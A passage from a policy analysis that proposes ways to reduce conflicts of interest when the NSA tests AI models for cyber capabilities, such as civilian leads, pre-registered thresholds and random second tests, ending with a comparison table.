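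The government could fix much of this by choosing different centres. NIST set one up for cybersecurity in 2014, which MITRE operates, and most of the Energy Department's national laboratories have the same legal status. Ten of the department's laboratories already belong to the TRAINS taskforce on AI testing. A centre under NIST or the Energy Department would still need the NSA's secrets, but the NSA couldn't cancel its contract. The centre should also send its report to CISA and the NSA on the same day, so that the NSA's director couldn't be the only one who knew the result.

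### Who may be a trusted partner?

The Federation of American Scientists memo also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would require more than being the developer's customer. An applicant would have to name a specific job in protecting critical infrastructure that the model would help with. It would also have to keep the model secure, log its use, and provide a public benefit in proportion to the commercial advantage the applicant gains.

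An earlier partnership lacked such rules. CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 and drew its first members largely from the biggest technology and security companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CISA never published clear criteria for joining, and its advisory committee eventually told it to explain how companies became members.

The maker of the hospitals' router would probably meet Liu's criteria if it could guard the model properly. A rural hospital probably couldn't, and would have to rely on the router's maker or on help from CISA. Writing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million, and maintaining them would cost less than $1 million a year. The criteria wouldn't correct a biased verdict, but they would give an agency less room to influence who benefits from it.

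The criteria could also include the 90-day deadline for reporting flaws, which a small developer probably couldn't impose by itself. The deadline should also bind any intelligence agency that became a partner.

### A civilian lead

Having a civilian agency make the determination would be more direct. CAISI or CISA would decide, and the NSA would advise, much as it does in the TRAINS taskforce. Neither civilian agency spies on foreign governments or runs offensive hacking operations that could use the result.

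A civilian judge must be able to disagree with the NSA, which is difficult in practice, and NIST failed to do so over Dual EC. CAISI knows much more about AI models than NIST's staff knew about Dual EC, but it is short-staffed. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A company that asks for this may prefer CAISI to the NSA, but it could also hope for an examiner that is easier to influence.

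Political pressure from the White House would also be a problem. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. Car buyers can see a bad crash score even if an official would prefer them not to. A civilian AI tester that can't publish lacks that protection. Moving the determination to CAISI would therefore work much better if Congress also gave it the right to publish at least its conclusions.

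Representative Gottheimer's bill for a mandatory review, by contrast, would give the verdict more force without changing who reaches it.

### A wall between testers and hackers

The NSA could also reduce the conflict on its own, using investment banks as a model. In 2003 ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion after investigators found that their analysts had recommended shares partly to please the banks' corporate clients. Under the settlement, bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay and could discuss companies with them only under supervision.

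An NSA version could keep offensive staff from using any model that a developer lent for testing. They could advise on a test, but someone would record their advice. The defensive side would decide the testers' promotions. These rules would take little time, reveal no secrets, and remove most of the agency's reason to drag out a test.

But the hackers and the testers would still share a director, who makes the determination. Outsiders would also have to trust that the wall was being enforced. The President's Review Group considered a similar problem with the office that checks whether NSA staff follow surveillance law. It called the office independent and professional, but thought people might believe that an agency's leaders could pressure any internal watchdog. It therefore wanted to move part of the checking to an outside board, just as companies have both internal and external auditors.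 An outside inspector with a security clearance could likewise check the log of who had used each borrowed model.

### Summaries and reports to Congress

Officials could respond to Hickok's and Senator Budd's objections to secrecy by publishing a document with almost no information in it. The government's only public report on software flaws, for example, leaves out how many flaws the government kept secret.

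A useful summary would have to state how many models the director examined and designated, how many tasks and attempts each test included, how long each test took, and whether the threshold had changed since the previous summary. None of this would help anyone write an exploit. A developer might learn roughly how hard it was to reach the threshold, so the summary could report whether the threshold had risen or fallen without giving the number.

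Even short public statements can be informative when readers have two to compare. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that an NSA news release in December 2026 called the AI companies' discoveries about encryption, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The NSA's joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office was more soothing. Both may be true, because the first was meant to get people to prepare and the second to keep them from panicking. But readers could see the difference in emphasis and ask about it.

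Congress can see more, including the original list of tasks. The intelligence committees could require notice within a week whenever someone removed a task or changed the threshold, but members might not understand what the change meant. The President's Review Group noted that Congress had abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and it wanted a new one outside the intelligence agencies but with access to their work. Without such an office, members would have to ask the NSA whether a change to its own test was reasonable.

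### A second test, chosen at random

Testing every model twice would be expensive and might not fit into 30 days. A second team could instead repeat a few tests after the verdict, and the NSA wouldn't know in advance which ones.

Suppose the NSA tests 20 models in a year and bias affects three of the verdicts. If a second team picks five of the 20 at random to retest, it has about a 60% chance of including at least one of the three. If it picks ten, the chance is about 89%. By Liu's estimates, five tests would cost roughly $3 million to $17 million, which is a lot for CAISI on its present budget but little for the Pentagon.

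The second team should record its result before it sees the NSA's, so that it can't simply agree. Even honest teams will sometimes differ. With a threshold of 22 tasks out of 40, two runs on the model that solves 60% of tasks would give opposite verdicts about a third of the time, so a single disagreement wouldn't mean much. But chance would be a poor explanation if the second team got higher scores on six models that the NSA itself used, and no such pattern appeared for other models. All six differences would fall in that direction by luck only once in 64 times.

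A second test can't settle an argument about acceptable risk, but an advocate with a security clearance could help. Before the NSA's director set a threshold, the advocate could argue for the people who would bear the consequences, such as the hospitals if the threshold was too high and the router's maker if it was too low. The President's Review Group proposed a similar role at the court that approves secret surveillance, which had heard only from the government's lawyers. In 2015 Congress created a panel of cleared outsiders whom the court's judges can call on.

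### Which would help most?

The easiest useful step is to set the tasks and the threshold before each test and give CISA a dated copy. CISA already works on the benchmark, so no new agency would learn its contents. This step and random second tests would together expose the biases that are hardest to see from outside, and the administration could do both without a new law. A civilian lead would remove more of the conflict but take longer, because CAISI or CISA would first have to hire people who can check the NSA's work. Splitting the NSA would take the longest and has the least evidence behind it.

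The table compares these proposals by the six routes by which an interest in attack could bias a verdict: the choice of tasks (1), the threshold (2), the effort put into the test (3), reporting (4), timing (5) and advice on safeguards (6).

| Proposal | Routes it would block or expose | Time | Secrecy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate defensive agency that makes the determination | All six, unless the Pentagon's leaders interfere | Years | Few new people learn the secrets | Two agencies compete for the same staff |
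| Separate commander for Cyber Command | None fully, since the NSA would still spy | Years | No change | Some duplicated work |
| Equities process in law | 4 and 5, for software flaws only | Days for each flaw | Little change | More reviewers |
| Research centres run the tests | 3, and partly 1 | Some of the 30 days | Dozens more people need access | 38–58 full-time staff |
| Published criteria for trusted partners | None directly, but the NSA has less influence over who benefits | Months to write | None | Five to ten staff at NIST |
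| Civilian lead with the NSA as adviser | All six, if the civilians can check the NSA's work | A year or more to hire | More civilians need clearances | Several times CAISI's present budget |
| Wall between testers and hackers | 5, and partly 1 and 6 | Weeks | None | Testers get less informal advice |
| Tasks and threshold fixed in advance, with a copy at CISA | 1 and 2 | Hours for each change | None, since CISA knows the benchmark | Very little |
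| Unclassified summaries | 4, and partly 2 and 5 | Days for each verdict | Developers learn a little about the threshold | Very little |
| Reports to Congress | 1, 2 and 4 | A week after each change | Some members and staff see the tasks | Congress needs technical staff |
| Random second tests | 3, and partly 4 | No delay to the verdict | A second team needs access | About $3–17 million for five tests |
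| Cleared advocate | 2, and partly 6 | Days before each change | One or two more people | A lawyer and a technical adviser |
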